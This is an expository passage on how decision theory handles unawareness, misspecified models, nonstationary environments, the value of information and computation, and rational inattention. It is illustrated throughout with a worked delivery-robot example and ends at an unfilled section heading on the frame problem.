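*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves that the simplest model of an unaware agent fails if unawareness has three properties that seem hard to deny. That model keeps the full list of states and limits what the agent knows about them. The paper gives the example of a man planning a house who does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants, as happened to the economist Oliver Hart. First, he does not know about the rule, and he does not know that he doesn't know. Second, he cannot know that he is unaware of this particular rule, because he would have to have thought of it. Third, because he has never thought of the rule, he is also unaware that he is unaware of it.

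Write Ω for the set of all states, K(E) for the states in which the agent knows that event E has happened, U(E) for the states in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ for "not". The three properties are:

- U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))
- K(U(E)) = ∅
- U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))

Standard models add that the agent knows whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The proof then fits on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

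Suppose the man is unaware of the rule. By the third property, he is also unaware of his unawareness. By the first, he therefore does not know the statement "he doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule." But by the second, that statement is true in every state, and he knows everything that is true in every state (K(Ω) = Ω). This contradiction means the model has no state in which he is unaware of anything. Dropping the assumption that K(Ω) = Ω does not help much. If an agent still knows whatever follows from each thing it knows, then an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

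Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of states in these models as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. An unaware agent's descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's, so later models give each agent its own, coarser state space. Schipper illustrates them with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that may lower the value by $20 but not of an innovation that may raise it by $20, while a potential buyer has thought only of the innovation. A model that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proposed in 2006 represents this with four state spaces. The analyst uses a space that contains both events, the owner reasons in one with only the lawsuit, and the buyer reasons in one with only the innovation. Each thinks that the other reasons in the fourth space, which contains neither event. The model lets an analyst describe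 what each person is unaware of, but it doesn't help the owner discover the innovation.

Some theorists think the ordinary state space can be kept. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps it by redefining what the agent knows. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, point out that the 1998 proof needs the three properties to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the properties hold in the state representing the actual situation, and the agent in that state is unaware of something. Their objection seems right, and it means the 1998 result is narrower than its title suggests.

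Fritz and Lederman also separate three things that people mean by awareness: attending to a matter, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to work out whether it is true. Most people know that there are more than four stars, but don't attend to the number until somebody mentions it. For machines, the distinction affects what needs fixing. If a robot's map has a variable for wetness but its planner skips it to save time, a better rule for allocating computation might solve the problem. If the map has no such variable, somebody or something must add one.

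In one of their models, the agent knows that she is unaware of something but not what it is, which gives her a reason to search.

### When searching for unknown actions works

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) adds such a search to a Markov decision process. The agent starts aware of only some of its possible actions. It has one extra action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. Examples of exploring include a first-time video-game player pressing keys to find out what they do and a mathematician looking for a new way to prove a theorem.

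The results depend on the discovery probability D(j, t), which is the chance that attempt number t succeeds after t − 1 failures, when j actions remain undiscovered. It may rise with t, as when someone feels along the edges of a new phone for the power button. It may also fall, as when the mathematician begins to suspect that no proof exists. Halpern and colleagues proved that an agent can learn to act nearly as well as if it had known every action from the start, provided that

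D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

No algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and the missing action would improve on the known ones.

If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the chance that the first t attempts all fail is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which is 75% after one attempt, 55% after ten and never below 50%. An agent that searches forever therefore has a 50% chance of never finding the action, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action is worth. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) instead, each attempt is again less likely to succeed than the last, but the chance that all t fail is 1/(t + 1), which falls to 1% after 99 attempts and approaches zero as the search continues.

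Learning can be slow even if the discovery probabilities add up to infinity. If their sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, the learning time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required reliability. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time is exponential. The algorithm that Halpern and colleagues propose assumes that actions it has not tried enough earn the highest possible reward. It stops exploring in a state once the discovery probabilities of its attempts there add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With ten states and a tolerance of 5%, the required total is 6.7. Reaching it takes about 670 unsuccessful attempts in each state if every attempt has a 1% chance of discovery, and about 1,200 if the chance on attempt t is 1/(t + 1).

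The algorithm takes D as an input, which is reasonable when designers understand the space they are searching. For example, the controls of a small helicopter have a limited range of settings, and trying them at random gives a constant chance of success. Nobody has a comparable figure for a robot searching for other things it could do in a building.

The guarantee also has a safety problem. It compares the robot's long-run average reward with a benchmark that rates each policy by the worst state it might start from. If the building has a stairwell that the robot can fall into but never leave, no policy rates higher than being stuck there, so a robot that falls in while experimenting still counts as near-optimal.

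### Fitting a discovery into existing beliefs

An agent that discovers a new possibility has to give it a probability, and Bayes' rule cannot do that. The best-known proposal is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø put forward in 2013. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the formula as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events that it already recognised. The discovery leaves their relative likelihood alone.

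Suppose the delivery robot learns that scaffolding may block the doorway, and that running into it has a utility of −20. If the new state has probability q, the rule assigns 0.7(1 − q) to an open door and 0.3(1 − q) to a shut one, keeping their ratio at seven to three. The door route is then worth 5.5(1 − q) − 20q, which exceeds the long route's 4 only if q is below about 0.06. The rule doesn't determine q, so it doesn't settle which route the robot should take. If the robot instead learns that the floor may be wet, the old state "door open" splits into a wet state and a dry one. If a fall also has a utility of −20, the robot should use the door only if the floor is wet on fewer than one in fourteen of the days when the door is open. The rule doesn't determine this fraction either, because it fixes only the total probability of the two new states, at 0.7.

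Even the part that the rule settles is open to dispute. *Unforeseen Evidence* notes that becoming aware of something can be informative. If the robot learns about wet floors by meeting a cleaner, and cleaners prop doors open, the meeting should also raise its probability that the door is open. The paper handles such cases by first extending the old probabilities to the larger list, then conditioning on what the agent has learned.

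A discovery may also come from someone with an interest in the result. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises the worry that if another player chooses what to reveal, the old ratios may no longer fit that player's incentives. For example, a landlord who tells a tenant about one possible defect may have picked that defect for a reason. The paper therefore applies the rule only to opponent types that the newly informed player cannot rule out.

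Karni and Vierø's original theory also did not cover agents that expect to discover new possibilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) reports that their 2017 paper and later work by Vierø added beliefs about such discoveries. An agent with these beliefs can reserve some probability for what it has not yet thought of, but it still has to decide how much.

### Decision trees with missing branches

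Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers an agent that expects it will have to revise its model. In his main example, from Homer, sailors passing the Sirens' island thought they were choosing between a short route and a detour. Their decision tree had no branch on which they heard the singing, stayed and died. The sorceress Kirke told Odysseus about that branch and added better ones, in which he could block his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast so that he could listen and survive. Hammond calls a tree that gains branches in this way *enlivened*. In a more ordinary case, an agency plans to deepen a village well and realises only after its first cost-benefit analysis that this may lower the water table under neighbouring villages.

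Before each decision in Hammond's procedure, the agent drops the branches that events have ruled out and adds detail to the remaining tree. The tree must still end somewhere, so at each cutoff the agent enters a *subjective evaluation*, a single number that estimates what the missing part would be worth if the agent could analyse it in full. It then chooses the best act by working backwards as usual, averaging where chance decides and taking the best option where the agent does.

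This offers a way to include "anything else behind the door" in the robot's model without naming an outcome for it. If the robot's decision tree is cut off at the open door, the robot should take that route only if the value assigned to going through is more than about 7.9. The original table had 10. A designer who suspects there are a few unpleasant surprises in the building could enter 7 instead, and the robot would go the long way round even if the designer hadn't thought of wet floors.

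A designer could just as easily enter 9, though, and the theory would not rule it out. Chess programs can evaluate a position by playing out many games from it, because they have the correct rules, but a simulated building will contain wet floors only if somebody has programmed them. Hammond accepts that full rationality would require a justification for these numbers, and that his framework does not cover surprises for which the agent has made no allowance at all. The framework could have helped Odysseus, who was warned about the Sirens, but not the earlier sailors who died without a warning.

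### Learning when every hypothesis is false

A *misspecified model* is one that contains no true hypothesis, even if it has a place for everything the agent will observe. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to a Bayesian learner with such a model, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution p. Under mild conditions, the learner's probability gathers on the hypothesis q that is closest to p, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

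Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over the possible observations x. If two hypotheses tie for closest, the learner may swing between them indefinitely.

Consider a learner who tosses a coin and believes that its chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, with equal probability. The true chance is 0.45. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.6931 to the log odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail subtracts ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.5596. The average change per toss is

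0.45 × 0.6931 − 0.55 × 0.5596 ≈ 0.0041

The true probability of heads, 0.45, is halfway between the two hypotheses, but its divergence from 0.6 is 0.0457, compared with 0.0498 from 0.3. This difference accumulates with every toss, so in the long run the learner becomes certain of 0.6. It then accepts even-money bets on heads, expecting to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per unit staked, but it loses 0.1 on average.

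Before the first toss, this learner would have put the chance of heads at 0.45, the average of 0.3 and 0.6. That happens to be correct, and the learner would have refused the bet, so the data made its decisions worse.

A simple check would expose the mistake. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and rarely fewer than 550. This coin gives about 450. The learner doesn't detect the mismatch, because Bayes' rule only compares its hypotheses with one another, and 0.6 fits the tosses better than 0.3. A designer can add a separate test that compares the leading hypothesis's predictions with what happened, and can also include more hypotheses from the start, even implausible ones. If the learner had included 0.45, but considered it a thousand times less likely than 0.6, the two would on average have become equally likely after about 150 tosses.

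### Wrong models that survive competition

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that does compare its model with a competing one. The agent uses one model at a time to update its beliefs and choose its actions, and tracks how well the competing model would have predicted the same outcomes. It switches when the likelihood of the data under the competing model, divided by the likelihood under its current model, exceeds a fixed threshold greater than 1.

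With a factor of 20, a competing model that uses 0.45 would displace the coin learner's firm belief in 0.6 after about 66 tosses on average. But Ba proved that some wrong models can survive against any competitor, including the true model. Such a model must have a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent's beliefs lead to actions whose outcomes match those beliefs exactly. An agent that used only this model must also have some chance of settling into the equilibrium and never leaving it. Finally, the agent's initial beliefs must be concentrated enough, or a well-chosen competitor will still displace the model.

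Ba applies this to investors. An extremely pessimistic investor stays out of the stock market and puts money in a safe asset, which performs as expected. An extremely optimistic investor buys shares and gradually learns what they return. Extreme pessimism is therefore more likely to last than extreme optimism.

The delivery robot can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it believes that the door is open on 30% of days, when the true figure is 90%. It takes the long route and gets the 4 it expected, although the door route would earn 8.5 on average. A model with the correct figure would make the same predictions about the long route, so the robot has no reason to switch. A robot with the opposite error would go to the door and soon find it shut.

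Considering more competing models doesn't always help the agent. If the number is unlimited, the agent may abandon even the true model, because some competitor will fit chance patterns in the data better. The agent can prevent this by limiting the number of models and requiring a larger advantage before it switches. Ba adds, in another version of *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, that a simple wrong model with entrenched beliefs can survive better than a complex correct one.

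These results suggest that comparing models works well as a repair when the agent's ordinary activity produces data that the models predict differently. Otherwise the robot has to visit the door now and then, even though the trip is a waste according to its current model. A related danger is the attentionally stable error, where the data are available but the agent's false belief gives it no reason to look at them. Ba's theory does not cover wet floors, because it assumes that every model assigns some probability to everything that can happen.

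### Drift, adaptive opponents and predictions that change their target

Berk's learner faced the same coin throughout, but in a *nonstationary environment* the rules or frequencies change over time. The right response depends on what causes the change.

*Drift* has causes that are independent of the agent. Suppose the robot's door was open on 70% of the last 1,000 days, and then a new security policy reduces this to 20%. If the robot estimates the probability from its whole record, it will keep using the door route for about 250 more days, at an average utility of −2 instead of the 4 it would get by going the long way. If it uses only the last 50 days, it will switch to the long way after about ten. But 50 days is a small sample, and under the old policy an estimate based on it would have fallen below the 0.6 threshold by chance about one day in twenty, sending the robot the long way unnecessarily.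 The best length of memory depends on how often policies change and by how much. If the designers can describe these changes, they can make the current policy part of the state in a POMDP. Otherwise, they have to guess how much of the past to discard.

Opponents who adapt create a different problem. Suppose an intruder has used the north entrance on 70% of nights, and a guard robot can watch only one of two entrances. If it relies on past frequencies, it will always watch the north one. An intruder who notices this will switch to the south entrance and never be caught. If the robot chooses an entrance at random each night with equal odds, it will catch the intruder half the time, whatever the intruder does. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that a best guarantee of this kind exists in every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

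A learning version needs no probabilities for the opponent's behaviour. The robot chooses at random, but gives more weight to the actions that have done better so far. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, for methods of this type with N actions, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the average expected loss exceeds that of the best single action in hindsight by at most √(ln N / (2T)). For two entrances and 10,000 nights, that is about 0.006. However, the comparison takes the intruder's moves as they were, so it does not account for how the intruder would have responded to a different guard. It also covers only the actions on the list, so the bound offers no protection if there is also an unwatched window.

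A prediction can also change what it predicts without anyone trying to defeat it. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard form in *Performative Prediction*. Let Q(θ) be the distribution of outcomes that results when someone puts predictor θ into use. Developers commonly deal with changing data by retraining:

θ_next = the predictor with the lowest expected loss on data from Q(θ_now)

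A predictor is *stable* if retraining on the data it has generated gives the same predictor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor if ε < γ/β. ε measures how strongly the outcomes respond to a change in the predictor, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data and the predictor. When the predictor forecasts a single number and the loss is squared error, the condition becomes ε < 1.

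Suppose a traffic service forecasts the number of cars on a bridge, and drivers stay away when the forecast is high, so the actual number is 100 − 0.5 × forecast. A forecast of 100 produces 50 cars. The service then forecasts 50 and gets 75, forecasts 75 and gets 62.5, and approaches 66.7, where the forecast comes true. If drivers react three times as strongly, the number is 100 − 1.5 × forecast. A forecast of 40 would now be correct, but retraining on the latest count doesn't lead the service to it. Starting from a forecast of 50, the service sees 25 cars, then 62.5, then about 6, then about 91, and its error grows each time.

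A stable predictor is accurate about outcomes it helped to produce, but those outcomes may not be good. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. Suppose a forecast of 5% leads to rates at which 5% of borrowers default, and a forecast of 20% leads to rates at which 20% do. Both forecasts are stable, and a bank that uses the second will see nothing wrong with it, like Ba's pessimistic investor. Defaults respond too strongly to the forecast in this example to satisfy ε < 1, a condition that would rule out a second stable forecast.

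*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that stable predictors can be far worse than the best available one. It also gave conditions under which a developer can find the best one directly, for example by first estimating how people react. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) allowed for reactions that depend on both the past and the current predictor. But in this literature "best" usually means the most accurate after people have reacted. A forecast that every borrower will default, which then causes every borrower to default, has no error, so the bank's designers would need a separate measure of what happens to borrowers.

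### From theorems to working systems

An impossibility theorem applies even to systems that nobody has built yet, if they meet its assumptions. If discovery probabilities shrink as fast as 1/(t + 1)², no future algorithm will reliably find the missing action, however fast the computer. But no finite record of attempts can show that a real search meets this condition, because any such record is compatible with both a finite and an infinite sum of discovery probabilities. The other theorems have similar requirements. To rely on the retraining result, for example, a developer needs to know how strongly people will react to predictors that nobody has tried.

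Theorems about the long run may also be a poor guide to test results. By Berk's result, the coin learner eventually becomes certain of 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the learner is more than 99% sure of one of its two hypotheses in about four runs out of five, but it favours 0.6 in only about 59% of runs. That figure reaches 98% after about 100,000 tosses. In many short tests, the learner would be convinced of 0.3. It would bet on tails at even money and make a profit, and a tester who looked only at its winnings would conclude that its model was sound.

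The mathematics also describes agents that follow a stated rule, such as Bayes' rule or Ba's switching factor. Nobody wrote such a rule into the language models that now run many AI agents, so these models may revise their beliefs better or worse than Berk's learner does. Finding out requires experiments, such as a 2026 test of when language models expand the set of hypotheses they consider.

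## How decision theory prices attention, and what the price leaves out

Decision theory treats looking, thinking and asking for help like any other acts, worth taking when their expected benefit outweighs the time and other resources they use. The *value of information* measures the benefit of an observation, and the *value of computation* measures the benefit of a step of reasoning. A third approach, *rational inattention*, subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility for every unit of information it takes in. In all three, the agent calculates the benefit from its own model, so the calculation leaves out whatever the model omits.

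### The value of information

The delivery robot's free look at the door, worth 2.7, is one case of a general formula:

VOI = Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)] − max over a of EU(a)

The sum runs over the possible results e of the observation, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a after the agent updates on e by Bayes' rule. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Ronald Howard, writing in the 1960s, with the first mathematical account of the economic value of information.

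For an agent that obeys Savage's axioms, this value is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. One bettor may know only that the champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse, while another knows that and much more. On the view Ayer criticised, both bettors have a correct probability relative to their own evidence, and it is hard to say why anyone should prefer the second bettor's.

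Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through Good's answer step by step. By Bayes' rule, P(e) × P(s | e) equals P(s) × P(e | s). The expected utility of looking first is therefore

Σ over e of [ max over a of Σ over s of P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s) ]

and the expected utility of choosing now is

max over a of [ Σ over e of Σ over s of P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s) ]

The two expressions differ only in the order of the first two operations. An agent that looks first picks the best act for each result, while an agent that chooses now picks one act for all of them. Looking first can't do worse, because the agent could still pick the same act for every result. In the robot's case, the expression for looking at the door first equals 8.2, and the one for choosing now equals 5.5.

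Others reached versions of this result before Good. Ramsey wrote one in the 1920s in a two-page note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Savage proved another in 1954. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who visited Cambridge in 1929 and 1930. Her example was a card lying face down, with a 3 in 13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. That chance falls for someone who notices a mark on the back and remembers that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. In a 1931 paper, she showed that a person making a series of bets can expect to gain at least as much with more information as with less.

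### What Good's proof assumes

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the assumptions the proof requires.

Decision theory's account of the value of information assumes that looking does not change anything that matters to the choice. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check and so uses it up. A robot that drives onto a floor to test whether it will hold makes the same mistake.

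The agent must also be sure that it will update properly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a brain worm to make him believe the opposite of what he sees has reason not to look.

Finally, the proof uses Savage's version of decision theory, and the theorem fails in Jeffrey's. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. An experimenter has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if a fairly reliable test predicted that the person would take that box alone. An agent that follows Jeffrey's theory takes only the opaque box, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Suppose the experimenter first offers a free look inside the opaque box, and warns that the predictions are just as reliable for people who accept. After looking, the agent would take both boxes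 whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines the free look. Few of a robot's observations have this structure, and for the rest the theorem is about as secure as anything in decision theory.

Skyrms extends the result to cases where the agent cannot say what it might observe, or will only think about a subject for a while. The agent needs only to trust its future opinions. For example, its present probability for a claim, given that its later probability will be 0.8, must be 0.8. But the extended proof still starts with a list of the relevant states of the world.

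### Two looks at the door route

Suppose now that the floor on the door route is wet with probability 0.05, independently of the door, and that taking the route when it is wet has a utility of −200. An agent that knows these figures values the door route at

0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × (−200) = −4.775

so it takes the long route, for 4. A free look at the floor would let it use the door route on dry days, for an average of 0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.425. The look is worth 1.425.

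A free look at the door, worth 2.7 in the original problem, is now worth nothing by itself. Even when the door is open, the door route averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so the agent would go the long way whatever it saw. Looking at both the door and the floor is worth 3.99, far more than the sum of the two looks' separate values, because the agent can then use the door route exactly when the door is open and the floor is dry.

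### The value of computation

Suppose the robot has already photographed the door and the floor but hasn't analysed the pictures. The analysis adds no new evidence from outside, but the robot doesn't know how it will come out, so it can value the analysis like an observation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to 1968, when Matheson derived it from Howard's work and Good independently proposed it for controlling a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory in the late 1980s and early 1990s. For a computation c,

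VOC(c) = (expected utility of the act chosen after c and the best further computation) − (expected utility of the best act now) − (expected cost of all that computation)

The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then acts. Hay and colleagues write this as a Markov decision process whose states are the results so far. Each computation lowers utility by a fixed amount, and the action *stop* yields the expected utility of the best act. They proved that an optimal agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (here, of knowing the utility of every act) divided by that fixed amount. In the robot's original problem, the value of perfect information is 2.7, so if each computation lowers utility by 0.1, an optimal agent performs at most 27 computations on average, though it may perform many more on a particular day.

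Finding the best sequence of computations is usually too hard, so Russell and Wefald assumed that each computation would be the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they showed that this assumption does not hold in general. A program based on the assumption still soundly beat, at Othello, a program that used a standard search method, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions.

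The photographs show how the assumption goes wrong. If each takes time worth 2 to analyse, analysing only the door picture gains 0 and analysing only the floor picture gains 1.425. Both gains are less than 2, so an agent that looks one step ahead analyses neither and takes the long route. A better plan is to analyse the door picture first, then the floor picture only if the door is open. This takes time worth 3.4 on average and gains 3.99. Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule may stop computing too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop.

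Hay and colleagues also explain why deciding what to think about differs from deciding what to try. A gambler learning which slot machine pays best loses money on every bad machine, so the usual rules for such problems avoid options that look poor. A Go program loses no more by simulating a bad move than a good one. Their rules account for this, and in their tests on Go, these rules produced better moves than the slot-machine rules did.

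In *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), Zhang considers when to start work on a question, using an imagined reader who has to count points in a sports report and may learn the question only after reading it. The reader can guess the question and count in advance, which takes little work but gives a correct answer on time only when the guess is right, or 60% of the time in Zhang's made-up figures. Building a general index of the report always gives the answer on time but takes nearly twice as much work. If the reader can't do that much work, guessing is better.

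### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention in 2003, partly to explain why spending and prices react slowly to news that anyone can read for free. His agent chooses how closely to watch the world, and pays for the information it uses. In one common version it maximises

E[U(a, s)] − κ × I(s; a)

where κ is the price of a bit and I is the *mutual information* between the state and the act:

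I(s; a) = Σ P(s, a) log₂( P(s, a) / (P(s) P(a)) )

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the agent acts without looking, its act is independent of the state and I is zero. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best policy chooses act a in state s with a probability proportional to

P(a) × 2^(U(a, s) / κ)

where P(a) is how often the agent chooses a overall.

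A full look at the robot's door provides 0.88 bits. If each bit reduces utility by 2, a robot that always looks carefully averages 8.2 − 1.76 = 6.44. It does better with a glance that provides only 0.55 bits. It then uses the door route on 95% of the days when the door is open and, by mistake, on 9% of the days when it is shut. The mistakes lower its average utility to 7.73, but the glance subtracts only 1.11, which leaves about 6.63. Once each bit reduces utility by more than about 12, the robot stops looking and always tries the door.

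The theory lets the agent choose any kind of observation, and it usually penalizes a bit about the door as much as a bit about the floor. Real sensors don't work this way. Sims's agent treats bits only as a penalty, but some search methods treat them as the goal and pick whatever observation should reduce uncertainty most. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that such a method can choose a computation worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one available. For the agent that knows about the wet floor, a look at the door provides 0.88 bits and is worth nothing by itself, while a look at the floor provides 0.29 bits and is worth 1.425. The paper also proves that gaining information and improving the decision coincide when the agent's task is to state probabilities and its answer is scored with a logarithmic penalty, but a robot choosing a route has a different task.

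### When to interrupt a person

At the end of the 1990s, a group at Microsoft Research used these ideas to decide when a computer should interrupt its user. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, called human attention the scarcest commodity in computing. Their rule was to send an alert when

net value of the alert = (expected cost of delay that it avoids) − (expected cost of the interruption)

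is positive. The first term depends on how fast a message loses value and on when the user would have checked anyway. Suppose an email loses 0.5 in value every minute and the user would otherwise read it in 20 minutes, so an immediate alert saves 10. An interruption costs 2 if the user is browsing and 20 if the user is listening to a presentation. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected cost is 7.4 and the computer should send the alert. If the calendar raises the probability of a presentation to 0.6, the expected cost is 12.8 and the email should wait.

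The system inferred what the user was doing from the calendar, the time of day, mouse and keyboard activity and the sound in the room. To estimate urgency, Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails, using clues such as the sender's place in the organisation and phrases like "as soon as possible". One of the researchers rated the urgency of 200 emails that had arrived over three days, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the classifier's estimates. That correlation is strong, but it comes from one person's inbox and doesn't measure whether the alerts helped anyone. The group was still developing the prototype that weighed the full net value of an alert.

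*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the follow-up projects, which focused on the cost of interruption. They included a program that forecast when people would be available and another, BusyBody, that learned a separate model of interruption costs for each user. An AI agent deciding whether to wake an engineer can likewise weigh the cost of interrupting against the harm a delay would do, but it has to estimate that harm from what it has already noticed.

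The email system had the same limitation. Its designers gave it a list of "mutually exclusive and exhaustive" states of the user's attention, and it learned urgency from past messages. If nothing in the training mail resembled "water is coming through the ceiling", the system had little basis for recognising such a message as urgent.

### The floor the robot has not thought of

The delivery robot's model includes the door but not wet floors. The robot values looking at the floor at exactly 0, because nothing it could see there would change its estimate of 5.5 for the door route. If looking takes any time, the robot won't look. It takes the door route every day and averages −4.775. If it looked at the floor and turned back whenever it saw water, it would average 5.425, which is 10.2 higher.

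Looking won't help if the robot sees the water and drives on, and a model with no state for water gives the robot no reason to turn back. The figure of 10.2 therefore assumes that something outside the model reacts, such as a fixed rule to stop when a picture resembles nothing in the training data.

*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) shows how to divide the gain. The *value of awareness* is the improvement when an agent starts to consider a neglected state, before it learns whether that state holds. If an engineer tells the robot that the floor is wet one day in twenty, it switches to the long route and improves from −4.775 to 4, a gain of 8.775. Looking then adds 1.425, for a total of 10.2. In the class of problems that Quiggin analyses, the total stays fixed as the options vary, so the more the agent gains from awareness, the less it gains from information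 afterwards. Here 86% of the benefit comes from knowing that floors can be wet, which doesn't require a camera.

The robot cannot work out either figure itself, because it has only its own model. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, points out that the probabilities used to assess an agent need not be the agent's own, so an engineer who knows the building can use the true ones to calculate that the robot ought to look. Better sensors and faster processors would not change the value of 0 that the robot assigns to looking. Even if information were free, Sims's agent would learn all about the door but have no reason to learn about the floor.

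Good's theorem doesn't help the robot either. It guarantees only that a free look won't lower expected utility by the robot's own model, and a look with a value of 0 meets that condition. Experience will eventually correct the robot, but there is a 51% chance that its first 13 trips all go well, and the first sign that anything is wrong may be a fall, with a loss of 200.

### Free information under the maxmin rule

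A designer who distrusts the robot's probabilities might use the maxmin rule, which ranks each act by its worst case. An agent following this rule may pay to avoid free information.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A maxmin agent prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Before it bets, someone offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent updates every probability function in its set by Bayes' rule. Red now has a probability of at least 1/3, but black may have a probability of zero, so the agent chooses "red or yellow". The agent can foresee that accepting the offer would leave it with a bet whose worst-case probability of winning is 1/3, whereas refusing would let it keep one that wins with probability 2/3.

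Good's argument fails because the agent will later make a different choice from the one it now prefers. If it could commit to "black or yellow" in advance, hearing about the ball would do no harm. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the conflict also disappears if the set of probability functions has a certain structure. But for this urn, imposing that structure means adding probability functions that contradict the one fact the agent is sure of, that a third of the balls are red. A designer who adopts the maxmin rule to make a robot more careful should therefore check that the rule doesn't also give the robot reasons to avoid information.

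### The cost of working out the price

Calculating the value of a look also takes time. Suppose looking at the floor lowers the payoff by 1, and calculating whether to look lowers it by 0.6. An agent with the right probabilities averages 4 if it always takes the long route and 4.425 if it always looks. If it does the calculation every day and then looks, it averages 3.825, which is less than either policy yields without the calculation. The agent could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that estimate also lowers the payoff, and deciding whether to make it raises the same problem again, without end.

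The difficulty is not just a matter of small overheads. Tuisov notes that finding the exact best allocation of computation is generally as hard as solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, go further and say that it is often harder. They proposed to stop asking which action is best, or which sequence of thoughts, and ask which *program* is best. A program l is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and an environment E if

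V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

where V is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in that environment. In the example with the wet floor, "always look at the floor" beats both the program that never looks and the one that calculates every time. It contains no calculation of the value of looking. The designer did that work once, before the robot was switched on, and the robot doesn't have to justify it again each morning.

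Russell and Subramanian built provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and used an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. Such results are tied to one machine, so the two researchers also defined a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any rival does on the original machine. A chess program that takes 10^50 times too long to move may be "rational in principle" by ordinary standards, but it would meet neither of the researchers' standards.

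Bounded optimality ends the regress for the robot, but the designer still has to specify the environment, E. If the designer's description of the building omits wet floors, a program that never looks at the floor is provably optimal for the building described. Icard makes explicit that all such results are conditional. They identify the best an agent can do, given its constraints and what counts as going well for it.

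### The frame problem

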